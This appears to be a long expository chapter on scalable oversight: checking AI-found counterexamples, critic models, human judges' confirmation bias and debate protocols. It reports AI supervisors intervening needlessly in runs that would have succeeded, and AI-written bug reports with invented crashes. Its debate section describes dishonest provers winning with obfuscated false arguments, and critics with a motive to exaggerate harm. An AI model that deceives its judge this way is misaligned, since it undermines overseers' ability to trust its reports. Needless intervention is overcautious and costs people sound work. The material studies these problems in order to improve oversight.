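Few people can assess the proof in detail. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the *Remarks*, admits that he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to do so. His co-author Daniel Litt, who knew the Golod–Shafarevich construction, soon convinced himself that the proof was correct. The model's proof was valid but more complicated than necessary. Another co-author, Will Sawin, noticed when he read it that it used several prime numbers where one is enough.

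OpenAI published the result with statements from mathematicians who had checked it. Kevin Buzzard, who no longer trusts many mathematicians on technical details, first asked whether anyone had formalised the counterexample in Lean, a proof checker, and learned that nobody had. In *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), on his blog Xena, he argues that proof-checking software should play a larger part in mathematics. A public repository, plby's *Erdos90*, now contains a formal proof in Lean, and Logical Intelligence reports in *Aleph Prover* that its own AI system produced another. A judge who trusts Lean no longer needs to know what a number field is, but still has to read the statement that the proof establishes.

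### Different groups with the same algebra

Alain Connes's rigidity conjecture concerns groups, which are collections of reversible operations that can be done one after another, such as rotations or the addition of whole numbers. Every countable group has a group von Neumann algebra, a system of operators on a vector space built from the group. Different groups can have the same algebra.

Two groups illustrate this. Both consist of the two-bit numbers 00, 01, 10 and 11. Addition in the first group ignores carries, so 01 + 01 = 00. Addition in the second carries but drops any overflow, so 01 + 01 = 10, and it takes four copies of 01 to get back to 00. The groups differ, but they have the same von Neumann algebra because the algebra does not depend on whether addition carries.

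Connes's conjecture applies only to groups that meet two conditions, so this pair does not refute it. He conjectured that if a countable group is ICC and has Kazhdan's property (T), no different group has the same algebra. In an ICC group, every element g other than the identity has infinitely many conjugates, which are the elements hgh⁻¹ for h in the group. Roughly, a group has property (T) if, whenever it acts on a space by rotations and almost fixes some direction, it fixes some direction exactly.

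On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced a counterexample that an internal version of Astra had produced. According to Weisstein's *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, the result gives infinitely many different groups that meet both conditions and share one algebra. This also answers Sorin Popa's later question of whether only finitely many such groups can share an algebra.

Shuoxing Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity*, gives another counterexample. Zhou found it mainly with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and other AI tools, and had a draft proof by 27 July. Zhou's construction and the one by OpenAI's model both combine a commutative group with a second group that acts on it. A Fourier transform turns the commutative group into a space on which the second group still acts. The von Neumann algebra depends only on that space, its measure of volume and the action, not on how the original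 elements add up. OpenAI's model changed the commutative group, so that one combined group has elements of order four and the other has none. Zhou kept both groups the same and changed how one acts on the other.

The groups are explicit and take only a few lines to write down, but a judge can't test them by running a program. To accept Zhou's pair, the judge has to follow proofs that both groups are ICC and have property (T), that the groups differ, and that their algebras match. The proof that the algebras match takes about two pages, while the proof of property (T), which only makes the pair admissible, takes about seven. Lean checked selected parts of the argument, and Zhou takes responsibility for the rest.

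The refutation does not affect a narrower conjecture that Cyril Houdayer formulated in 2023. Zhou reports that experts had come to see the original as too broad once they knew of many more groups with property (T). Houdayer's version covers only lattices in certain continuous symmetry groups, the examples that had inspired Connes, and the groups used in the refutation are not of that kind.

### When the formal statement misses the conjecture

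A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* points out that somebody still has to confirm that this statement is the real problem. A small omission from the statement can turn a famous conjecture into one that is easy to refute.

The Jacobian conjecture applies only to number systems of characteristic zero, where repeatedly adding 1 to itself never gives 0. In arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, the polynomial x + x² has derivative 1 + 2x = 1, but it sends both 0 and 1 to 0. If a formal statement left out the characteristic-zero requirement, the checker would accept this polynomial as a counterexample even though it falls outside the actual conjecture. The formal statement that Ramos and colleagues used includes the requirement.

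The word order of a formal statement also matters. Refuting Erdős's conjecture requires a single ε that works for larger and larger sets. If the formal statement instead lets each set have its own ε, ordinary square grids satisfy it, even though they don't refute the conjecture. For example, a five-by-five grid has 25 points and 40 pairs at distance 1, which is more than 25^1.14, so ε = 0.14 works for that grid. Larger grids have suitable values too, but these shrink towards zero.

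The network example needed extra care because Ramos and colleagues define a transport problem by listing the routes each customer may use, and their definition doesn't require the list to be complete. Someone could therefore create a counterexample by leaving out a cheap route. To rule this out, Ramos and colleagues also proved that the six listed routes are the only ones in the network. A judge who read only the final theorem would not know that this proof was needed.

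Connes's conjecture leaves more room for mistakes because a formal version has to define property (T), von Neumann algebras and what it means for two algebras to be the same. If the last definition compared only the underlying vector spaces, any two different groups that meet Connes's conditions would count as a counterexample. Few people can judge whether all these definitions are right, and a proof checker can't verify that they are.

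However, a defect in one formal statement would not rescue the conjecture. Zhou states the result in ordinary mathematical language, so a judge can compare it directly with Connes's proposal. A paper on Anthropic's website, *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, gives another explicit pair, built from whole-number vectors and matrices, also with an ordinary proof. Defending the conjecture would require finding a mistake in each argument or in the standard Fourier step they share. Weisstein's entry in the reference work MathWorld treats the conjecture as disproved.

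### Gowers on proofs and counterexamples

Gowers first heard of the unit distance result in a video call and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent the evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be obsolete. The next morning he was relieved to learn that the model had disproved the conjecture.

His reason, given in the *Remarks*, is that a proof seemed to require a major new idea, whereas he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things until it got lucky. He says only that a counterexample left this possibility open, not that the model worked this way.

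He makes this more precise by asking how many hints an expert would need to reconstruct an argument. If the hints take k bits and the expert then needs time t, he estimates the difficulty as roughly 2^k + t, because an expert without hints could try every sequence of k bits. There are about a thousand sequences of ten bits and about a billion of thirty, so a long list of surprising ideas is far harder to find than a short one.

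Gowers thinks an expert would need only a short list of hints to solve the unit distance problem. The hints are to look for a counterexample, then to generalise the best known construction. Sawin suggested a further hint, to use number fields of increasing degree while keeping certain primes bounded. The first hint takes only one bit to state, but it was worth more than that because most experts believed the conjecture. Gowers had thought about the problem a little and never considered trying to disprove it. He suspects that Guth and Katz's proof of a related Erdős conjecture would need a longer list.

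Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, makes a similar point in his part of the *Remarks*. To find the counterexample, a person would have had to work seriously on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, expect other number fields to help, and know the relevant theory. Few mathematicians met all these conditions. On this view, AI models have done well partly because they spend time on possibilities that people had dismissed.

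Gowers calls all this speculation. He suggests that AI may have an advantage on certain kinds of problem rather than being about to overtake mathematicians in general, but he doesn't expect its advantage to stay that limited. He bets that AI will soon solve many problems that nobody can dismiss as easier than they looked.

Six months later Alpöge announced a result that would support that bet. Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) reports that on 20 November he published a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis is a universal claim, so a single misplaced zero of the Riemann zeta function would refute it. The proof takes 17 million lines of Lean. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*,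 independent mathematicians ran several proof checkers on it and found every step valid. People still have to confirm that the formal statement correctly expresses the hypothesis and work out why the proof succeeds.

On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released a 79-page paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. They claim that an initially calm fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force, which would be a counterexample to the conjecture that this never happens. But according to Hindustan Times, they had not released a numerical certificate that their proof depends on, so outsiders could not fully check the proof.

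Andrew Blumberg, a mathematician at Columbia University, told Mashable that one counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture matters much less than a proof would have, according to Smithsonian magazine. He thinks it mostly shows that there are "a lot of polynomials", and argues that Smale cared about the problem because he expected a solution to explain something. Mathew, who suggested the problem, also wants an explanation of why the map works. Tao has provided part of one, but only after the refutation. Bloom, however, thinks the unit distance result taught mathematicians that number theory has more to contribute to such geometry problems than they had suspected.

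A judge can reject the Jacobian conjecture without such an explanation, but anyone who wants to repair it needs one, because the two points alone don't suggest which extra condition would make it true.

### Failed searches

These successes do not show how often AI models find a counterexample when one exists. Litt observes in the *Remarks* that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from running models on whole lists of problems, of which they solve some. Companies announce the problems they solve but usually don't report the failures. OpenAI published 722 papers of AI-generated results in October 2026 and has since retracted some because of mistakes, according to *From solving to 'digesting'*, a mathematician's commentary published by CNA. Neither the number of papers nor the retractions show how many problems the model attempted.

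Selection does not weaken any individual refutation. The map sends the two points to the same point, however many attempts Claude needed to find it. But selection matters when judging conjectures that survive. The two-variable Jacobian conjecture has survived so far, although many people now have both a reason to attack it and a model that helped to refute the three-variable version. As with critics of programs, how strongly this supports the conjecture depends on the detection rate, which cannot be determined from the announced disproofs.

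Even a complete record of attempts on open problems would not establish a model's detection rate on false conjectures. Some of the open conjectures are true and have no counterexample, and nobody knows which ones. The share of open problems that a model refutes is therefore lower than its detection rate. To measure that rate, researchers would need false conjectures with counterexamples that they know and the model has never seen, much like the faults an auditor plants in programs to test a critic.

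## Criticisms that a judge has to weigh

Much of what people ask AI systems to write can't be tested by running it, as a contest program can, and has no precise statement that defines what would make it false, as a conjecture does. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a story about a quiet king who does all the work himself. The narrator ends by thanking "king Steve. Minecraft Steve". A summary places the story in a medieval kingdom, and a critic objects that the setting is a video game. A judge can find the word "Minecraft" in seconds, but no program can decide whether omitting it makes the summary a bad one.

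When a judge has to weigh a criticism, a persuasive critic can win against a good proposal as well as a bad one.

### The cost of false criticism

Suppose 10% of proposals are bad, and the critic persuades the judge of a serious flaw in 80% of the bad proposals but also in 40% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, the judge rejects 80 of the 100 bad ones and 360 of the 900 good ones. Only 80 of the 440 rejected proposals, or 18%, are bad.

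The critic is twice as likely to succeed against a bad proposal as against a good one, so its success only doubles the odds that the proposal is bad, from one bad proposal for every nine good ones to two for every nine. A better detection rate would hardly help. Even if the critic succeeded against every bad proposal, only 22% of the proposals it succeeded against would be bad. Reducing false alarms helps far more, as the table shows for a critic that still catches 80% of bad proposals.

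| Good proposals wrongly rejected | Successful criticisms per 1,000 proposals | Share that concern a bad proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 440 | 18% |
| 10% | 170 | 47% |
| 5% | 125 | 64% |
| 1% | 89 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 81 | 99% |

If the judge rejects a proposal only after confirming a failure, false alarms approach zero. The few that remain come from inadmissible cases and wrong reference answers, as in the experiments on programs. However, the critic may not be able to demonstrate every flaw it can describe. Suppose it can demonstrate a failure in only half of the bad proposals, and the judge wrongly rejects 1% of the good ones. Then 85% of successful criticisms are right, but the judge accepts 50 bad proposals, compared with 20 when it relied on persuasion. The share of accepted proposals that are bad rises from 3.6% to 5.3%, but the judge also accepts 351 good proposals that the persuasive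 critic would have defeated.

A second critic could also reduce false alarms. If two such critics made their mistakes independently and the judge rejected a proposal only when both succeeded, the share of rejected proposals that are bad would rise from 18% to 31%. But two language models may find the same wrong objection convincing, and so may the judge.

### OpenAI's critique study

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticise summaries of one aspect of a story or article, such as its setting. They asked paid labellers to list every flaw they could find in a summary, and showed half of the labellers eight model-written critiques.

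Labellers who were shown critiques found about 50% more flaws than those who weren't. They found at least one flaw in 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% for labellers without critiques. This doesn't prove that the critiques were right, because the labellers might have accepted false suggestions.

To check this, Saunders and colleagues had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Labellers found the intended flaw 27% of the time without the critiques and 45% with them. The writers of the summaries also judged whether the labellers' other criticisms were valid. They accepted 73% of those from unaided labellers and 71% of those from assisted ones, so the proportion barely changed. But assisted labellers made more criticisms, both valid and invalid. Valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and these figures imply that invalid ones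 rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

All of these misleading summaries were flawed, so the test could not measure how often a critique turns people against a sound summary. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one. People comparing two critiques agreed on which was more helpful only about 75% of the time. The task was also fairly easy, taking a person about ten minutes according to OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), so the results may not carry over to work that people struggle to evaluate.

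The study also compared a model's ability to recognise a flawed answer with its ability to state the flaw. The model wrote two answers to the same question, and the researchers chose between them in two ways. First, they chose the answer that the model rated less likely to be flawed. Second, they had the model criticise both answers, asked people to judge how severe each valid criticism was, and chose the answer with the milder criticism. If the model's ratings pick better answers than its criticisms do, it may be detecting flaws that it doesn't state.

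The ratings worked better than the criticisms for summaries, and larger models did not narrow the gap. The ratings also worked better on a version of the satisfiability problem, where a valid criticism only has to name a part of the formula that the proposed values make false. The criticisms worked better on addition and on reading-comprehension questions. Some of the gap on summaries may arise because a model recognises the style of a labeller who often writes poor summaries, and rates a summary badly without noticing any particular mistake. But if a critic detects a real flaw and can't state it, the judge has nothing to check.

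### CriticGPT

Two years later OpenAI tested critics that wrote comments on programs instead of finding inputs that made them fail. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to quote parts of a program and explain what was wrong with them. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered program, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that people would rate highly.

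The contractors could check critiques against the inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues expected them to struggle with obscure claims about an unaltered program, and the contractors did agree less about which critiques were better when they had no known bug to refer to. Critics trained only on unaltered programs performed much worse.

CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves. These contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. For bugs that ChatGPT had made on its own, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But it also reported more nonexistent bugs and raised more trivial complaints than people did.

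Critiques that caught more real bugs also tended to invent more, because a longer list of complaints is more likely to contain both. McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off by generating 28 critiques of each program and choosing the one with the highest sum of a predicted human rating and a bonus for each passage it criticised. A larger bonus selected longer critiques, which caught more bugs and made more false claims. They did not know which balance would be best for training a model on the resulting judgments.

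Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some of them. Their reviews were more thorough than those of contractors working alone, but contained more false or trivial complaints. CriticGPT's own reviews contained even more of these complaints. A person can therefore filter out some false criticism, but not all of it.

McAleese and colleagues also ran a critic on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about programming, that a contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures are not directly comparable, since the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged. Nobody established how many of those problems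 were real and how many the contractors wrongly accepted because of the critique.

Some comments of this kind lead directly to a counterexample. In one of the paper's examples, a program should open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". CriticGPT wrote that the program checks only the start of the file's path, so it could also open files in a folder with a similar name. The judge can test this by creating a folder called "/safedir-old" and asking the program to open a file in it. If the file opens, the judge has a counterexample and doesn't have to decide whether the comment sounds right.

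### FindTheFlaws

A judge can reject a bad proposal for the wrong reason. To measure this, researchers need to know where each error is as well as which answers are wrong. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, assembled five datasets with this information:

- Adversarial MedQA has medical questions with answers written by language models, which clinicians annotated.
- GPQA Diamond Plus has difficult science questions, with flawed solutions written by experts.
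- Modified TheoremQA has questions that require mathematical or scientific theorems, with solutions written step by step by language models.
- Python650 has arguments by language models for and against proposed programs, with experts' explanations of what is wrong with the faulty arguments.
- CELS has answers about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language, with an expert verdict on each sentence.

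The tested models dated from 2024 and 2025 and included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Each model had to decide whether a piece of reasoning was correct and, if not, identify the error. Another language model compared the tested model's explanation with the expert's. The table shows how often the best model identified the error in flawed reasoning.

| Dataset | Best model | Comparison | Source of the comparison |
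|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | 80.4% | 34.4% | One clinician |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 69.1% | 78.5% | o3, given the correct solution |
| Modified TheoremQA | 87.4% | 90.5% | o3, given the correct solution |
| Python650, all faulty arguments | 76.8% | 59.6% | Human experts |
| Python650, right verdict for a wrong reason | 40.1% | 26.4% | Human experts |
| CELS, Lojban | 86.6% | 86.7% | One expert |
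| CELS, surgery | 81.9% | 84.6% | Majority of three clinicians |

Models that were equally good at recognising flawed reasoning could differ in how well they located the error. On the GPQA questions, for instance, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but clearly worse at locating the error. So a critic's correct verdicts don't show that its explanations are right.

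The hardest arguments reached the right verdict about a program for a wrong reason. A judge who believes such an argument may try to repair the wrong part of the program, as with some of ARBITER's diagnoses. The best model identified the mistake in only 40.1% of these arguments, and people in 26.4%. Recchia and colleagues note that the experts often disagreed about these arguments, so some may have no single clear error.

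The science questions posed a similar difficulty, because even when o3 could compare a flawed solution with the correct one, its account of the first error matched the solution author's only 78.5% of the time. A judge can reject a program that fails on some input without deciding which line is wrong. Arguments in prose have no such test, and people can disagree about where an argument went wrong even after they know its conclusion is false.

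### Judges who already hold a view

A judge usually sees the proposal before the criticism and often knows that the proposer is right most of the time. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) studies how this knowledge affects people evaluating an AI system's answers.

In an influential 2022 study, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than people or the model alone. This suggested that people could catch a model's mistakes by questioning it. But when Recchia and colleagues examined the conversations about MMLU, a collection of factual exam questions, they found that people did best when they asked the model nothing. People sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong.

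They suggest that people answered the questions they knew and copied the model's answers to the others. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions, and the model answers 70% of any set correctly. The person scores 55% by guessing the rest. If they copy the model's answers to the rest instead, the pair scores 82%. The pair does better than either alone, but the person hasn't detected any of the model's errors on questions they couldn't already answer. On those questions, which are the ones that scalable oversight concerns, the pair does no better than the model.

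The conversations can't prove that people used this strategy, since people may have talked longer about harder questions. Bowman and colleagues' other task, in which people answered questions about long stories they had no time to read, showed no such pattern.

Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom. Each answered 48 two-option questions about law, surgery and Lojban. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4 and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They were told that GPT-4's answers were correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of the freelancers also received six questions written by GPT-4 to guide their research.

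The group with guidance got 73% right and the group without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so people would have done about as well by copying them without any research. On average, their research raised their confidence in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though by less than when it was right. Several participants said they had found nothing that contradicted the answer and had taken this as support for it.

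The participants' search was weak. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggested lines of research were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. A participant could follow all six suggestions and still miss the decisive fact.

The experiment had no critic and used lay judges and a 2023 model, but it does show that time and access to sources are not enough to make a judge independent. A judge who expects the proposer to be right may dismiss a sound criticism written in prose, and one who expects the critic to be right may accept a false one. Recchia and colleagues think the judge should ideally start out neutral and not know which answer the system under review favours. This is hard to arrange when the proposal is a single plan that the judge has to accept or reject.

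### Tests of newer models

False and missed criticisms remained a problem in experiments from 2026. *Tampered ML* (2026) tests whether language models can tell which of two proposed machine-learning experiments is sounder when they differ only by one planted flaw. Frontier models missed many of the flaws, and their choices partly depended on which proposal came first. This comparison should be easier than ordinary review, where the reviewer has no version without the flaw to compare against.

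*ReplayRCA* (2026) measured false alarms by AI supervisors that watch other AI agents work and may step in. It replayed the same run with and without the intervention to see whether the agent would have succeeded by itself. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna intervened in 8 of 25 runs that were going to succeed, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 2 of 25. With so few runs, GPT-6 Luna's true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 54%. These needless interventions did little harm, because the agents still succeeded almost as often. But a judge who wrongly rejects a sound proposal loses all of its value.

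The measured benefit of criticism also depends on the judge. *RAudit* (2026) compares two judges on the same 1,000 problems about cause and effect. It counts the wrong answers that models corrected after a critique and subtracts the right answers they abandoned. With GPT-4o as the judge, the critiques helped four of five models on balance. When the newer GPT-5.2 judged the same cases, three of the five models fell into a different category of behaviour. If a study relies on one AI judge, an apparent benefit of criticism may therefore be due to that judge's leniency.

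### Vulnerability reports to curl

Maintainers of open-source software have had to judge AI-written criticism for several years, without a controlled experiment to establish which reports are true. A well-documented case is the curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data over the internet and used to pay people who reported security vulnerabilities. According to *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), the project ended these payments in early 2026 after a surge of poor reports, when the share describing real vulnerabilities had fallen below 5%.

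In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, describes a false report. It claimed that a certain function made curl crash, and it included output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program. The function did not exist, the debugger session was invented and the crash did not happen. A judge who only read the report would have been trusting the critic's account of a test, so a refutation like this is decisive only once the judge has repeated the crash.

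Such reports succeed partly because they read well. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) cites evidence that readers prefer AI-written explanations for their clarity even when the explanations are wrong. A maintainer can no longer take clear writing as a sign that the reporter did careful work.

The reports then improved. By April 2026, 15–16% were confirmed vulnerabilities and another 30% were ordinary bugs, according to Elektroniktidningen's *Nödrop*. Stenberg mainly credits better AI tools, according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, and points out that many other projects have seen the same change. Ending the payments may also have discouraged careless reporters, but that would not explain the improvement in other projects.

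More accurate reports did not reduce the maintainers' work. Stenberg estimates that assessing a report takes hours to days, and that good reports take longer than bad ones. In *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, he recounts that curl received about ten reports a day for several days in October.

Many of the remaining disputes concern what counts as a vulnerability. In May 2026 curl's maintainers received an analysis of its code by Anthropic's model Claude Mythos, which listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The maintainers accepted one, of low severity, according to @IT's *curl作者がクローズドの「Mythos」による17万8000行のコード分析結果を公開 性能をどう評価？* (2026). They classed another as an ordinary bug. The other three were limitations that curl's documentation already described. The model may have been right about what the code does in those cases, but the maintainers had never promised that it would behave differently.

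Liu and colleagues looked for the same patterns in 120,918 bug reports from 101 projects. When people used AI to reproduce a failure, the odds that maintainers confirmed the bug were 2.25 times as high, which is the difference between a 25% chance of confirmation and a 43% chance. The odds were 1.42 times as high when people used AI to diagnose the problem, while using it to write the report made no clear difference. These are correlations, and real bugs may be easier to reproduce, but the results fit the view that a demonstration helps a judge more than good prose does.

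AI-written demonstrations need checking too. Maintainers rejected 23.5% of them, compared with 5.1% of others. Liu and colleagues submitted 53 reports of their own on bugs that AI had discovered, after verifying the claims and making sure each failure was reproducible. When the paper was written, maintainers had confirmed 37, rejected two and not yet decided on 14.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The US defence research agency DARPA built this requirement into its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition for systems that find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. *PatchIsland* (2026) explains that a system earned points for discovering a vulnerability only if it submitted an input that triggered it. The organisers supplied the harness, a small program that passes inputs to the software under test, so a competitor could not cause a crash by calling the software in a way its documentation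 forbids.

According to *SoK* (2026), an input of this kind earned one to two points, while a successful repair earned three to six. To discourage guessing, the rules multiplied the points for each challenge by a factor that rewarded accurate submissions, as *ATLANTIS* (2025) describes. A system that submitted many bad entries hoping a few would score could lose points on its good ones.

The organisers could confirm a vulnerability by running one input, but they also checked repairs by hand after the competition. A repair has to stop every input that exploits the vulnerability and leave the rest of the program working, so one that passes all the available tests may still be wrong.

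Requiring a crash also excludes some serious flaws, such as a program that runs normally but shows one user another's private records. For flaws that nobody has turned into a test, the rule reduces false alarms but misses more errors, as in the calculation above.

### Deciding whether a flaw matters

Even a criticism that everyone accepts may not justify rejecting a proposal, because nearly every long proposal has some flaw. If a plan has 200 steps and each has an independent 1% chance of containing a small mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is 87%. A critic can usually refute the claim that such a plan contains no mistakes by finding a single one, but the judge learns very little from this.

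The same happens with short texts. Saunders and colleagues found that people could criticise most of the one-paragraph summaries written by even their best models. AI critiques helped people find flaws of every severity, but the largest increase was in minor ones. If a judge rejected every summary that drew a valid criticism, most would fail, and the critic would have no reason to look for serious errors because trivial ones would work just as well.

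Even when a demonstration shows that a flaw is real, a judge still has to weigh how serious it is. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) reports that an Anthropic service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in November 2026, along with inputs or programs to reproduce them. The service itself rated 44 of them low severity and one medium. Even if all 45 demonstrations work, they give users little reason to stop using curl.

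The curl project handles this by ranking flaws. Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg as observing in May that the project's last high-severity vulnerability dated from October 2023. In October 2026, because reports were increasing, the project began handling low- and medium-severity ones in public and keeping only the more serious ones private until they are fixed. Ranking a flaw takes judgment, because a crash may be harmless or may let an attacker take over a computer, depending on who can trigger it and what the program can access. Stenberg considers AI good at finding bugs but still weak at understanding this context.

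Severity also determines how much evidence a judge needs. In the first example, only 2 in 11 successfully criticized proposals (18%) were bad. Rejecting such a proposal is still the better choice if adopting a bad one would do more than 4.5 times as much harm as losing a good one. A judge might therefore reject a design for a chemical plant on weak evidence of a possible explosion, but should ask for stronger evidence before rejecting a summary. This gives critics a reason to exaggerate the harm, since the judge will require less proof if the alleged harm is worse.

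It helps to set the threshold for a serious flaw before the critic starts. The claim "This summary has no flaws" invites trivial objections. "This summary leaves out nothing that would change whether the patient should have the operation" is also a universal claim, but any counterexample to it matters. The critic has to name an omitted fact and explain how it would change the decision. The judge can look up the fact in the patient's records, but may still need a surgeon to determine whether it would change the decision.

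If each flaw has to pass a threshold on its own to count, a judge can miss the combined harm of many small flaws. For example, a budget may contain fifty underestimates that are each too small to matter but together cause the money to run out. To refute the claim that the budget is sufficient, the critic has to add them up, and the judge then has to check all fifty.

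## Debate over arguments with many steps

If a critic speaks only once, the judge has to assess its whole objection. In a debate, the proposer has to answer the critic, and each answer narrows the dispute until the judge can settle it with one small check.

### From a whole argument to one step

Suppose a proposer claims that a long argument is sound. This is a universal claim that every step is correct, so one false step is a counterexample. The critic names a step it considers false. The judge may be unable to assess that step, since a single step can summarise a lot of work, so the proposer has to defend it with substeps. The claim that every substep is correct is also universal, and the critic again names one it considers false. The debate continues until it reaches a step simple enough for the judge to check.

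The proposer defends a step by giving substeps that would together establish it. If the step is false, at least one substep must be false. A critic that can always find a false substep can keep challenging them until it reaches a false elementary step. If the step is true, the proposer can defend it with true substeps, and the critic never reaches a false one. The judge has to confirm that the substeps would establish the step, but can ignore the substeps that the critic doesn't challenge. If every step splits into ten, the critic needs six choices to narrow a million elementary steps down to one.

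*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software. A proposer submits a large change to a program, and the critic claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The proposer traces the calculation, and the critic disputes a line that calls a software library. The proposer cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that it describes a different version from the one the company runs. The judge can check which version the company runs without understanding the rest of the change.

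### What optimal debate can decide

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a safety method in 2018. They proved that if both debaters play optimally, a judge limited to efficient procedures can decide any question in PSPACE, a class that includes deciding whether formulas with long alternations of "for every" and "there is" are true.

In a debate over the claim "for every x there is a y such that exactly one of them is true", the critic chooses x, the proposer chooses the opposite value for y, and the judge sees that the proposer was right. If the claim is instead "there is a y such that for every x exactly one of them is true", the proposer has to choose y first, and the critic wins by giving x the same value. With hundreds of variables, the judge may be far from able to work out the best move, but still only has to substitute the final values into the formula.

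A debate's verdict is weaker evidence than a counterexample. The case n = 40 refutes the prime formula regardless of how well anyone argues, but a proposer can lose a debate about a true formula by choosing one bad value. The judge can trust the outcome only if both sides debated well.

As Li, Xun and colleagues point out in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), finding which of the proposer's subclaims are flawed may take the critic much more computation than it took to produce them. The proof avoids this difficulty by assuming that both debaters can solve any problem in PSPACE, which real AI systems cannot do. It also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake in the final check.

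### Obfuscated arguments

In 2020 Beth Barnes described obfuscated arguments, which can arise in debate when the debaters have limited computing power. An obfuscated argument is a false argument whose faulty step neither side can feasibly locate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues retell an example in which x is the product of two very large random primes. An efficient test shows that x is not prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them.

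In one example, a dishonest proposer claims that a composite number x is prime. It divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. When the critic picks a range, the proposer divides that into ten more. To win, the critic has to keep picking a range that contains a factor until it reaches the factor itself. Both debaters know that x is not prime because they have run a primality test, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, so the critic doesn't know which range to pick. The judge could run the test too and ignore the debate, but most questions have no such test.

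An argument may have 1,000 equally plausible steps, exactly one of them false. A critic that knows which step is false can name it and win at once, but a critic that knows only that a false step exists has to guess, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. Grouping the steps doesn't help, because the probability of picking the right group of 100, then the right ten, then the right step is still 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/1,000. The critic would need 693 debates, with a fresh guess in each, for an even chance of finding the false step at least once.

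Training on the outcomes of such debates would hardly discourage dishonesty, because a proposer wins 999 times out of 1,000 with the false argument and every time with a sound one. Letting the critic win just by claiming that there is a flaw somewhere would not help, because it could claim the same about a sound argument.

### Prover–estimator debate

The protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, first published in June 2025, no longer asks the critic to find the flaw. The proposer, here called the prover, breaks the claim into subclaims and decides which one to pursue. The critic, here called the estimator, only states how likely each subclaim is to be true. The debate runs as follows:

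1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. The prover bets that this probability is too high or too low, or declines to bet. It then breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability to every possible combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A trusted random draw picks one combination according to those probabilities, and an agreed rule determines whether the claim would then be true. The result counts as 1 if it would be true and 0 if not. The prover's bet wins or loses the difference between this result and the estimator's earlier probability.
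5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the two repeat the exchange for it. In the last round, the judge's decision replaces the random draw.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The prover also receives a small reward at the start if a random draw from the estimator's first probability matches the prover's answer. The stakes grow each round, so an honest prover that eventually exposes a bad estimate recovers everything it lost earlier.

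Under the simplifying assumption that the judge can check any step directly, the prover gains nothing from the earlier argument with one false step in 1,000. The estimator can determine that the conclusion is false and that exactly one step is false, but not which step. It therefore gives the conclusion a probability of 0 and treats all 1,000 possible locations of the false step as equally likely, so each step has a 99.9% chance of being true. Every random draw from these possibilities contains one false step, so the conclusion is always false, which matches the estimator's probability of 0.

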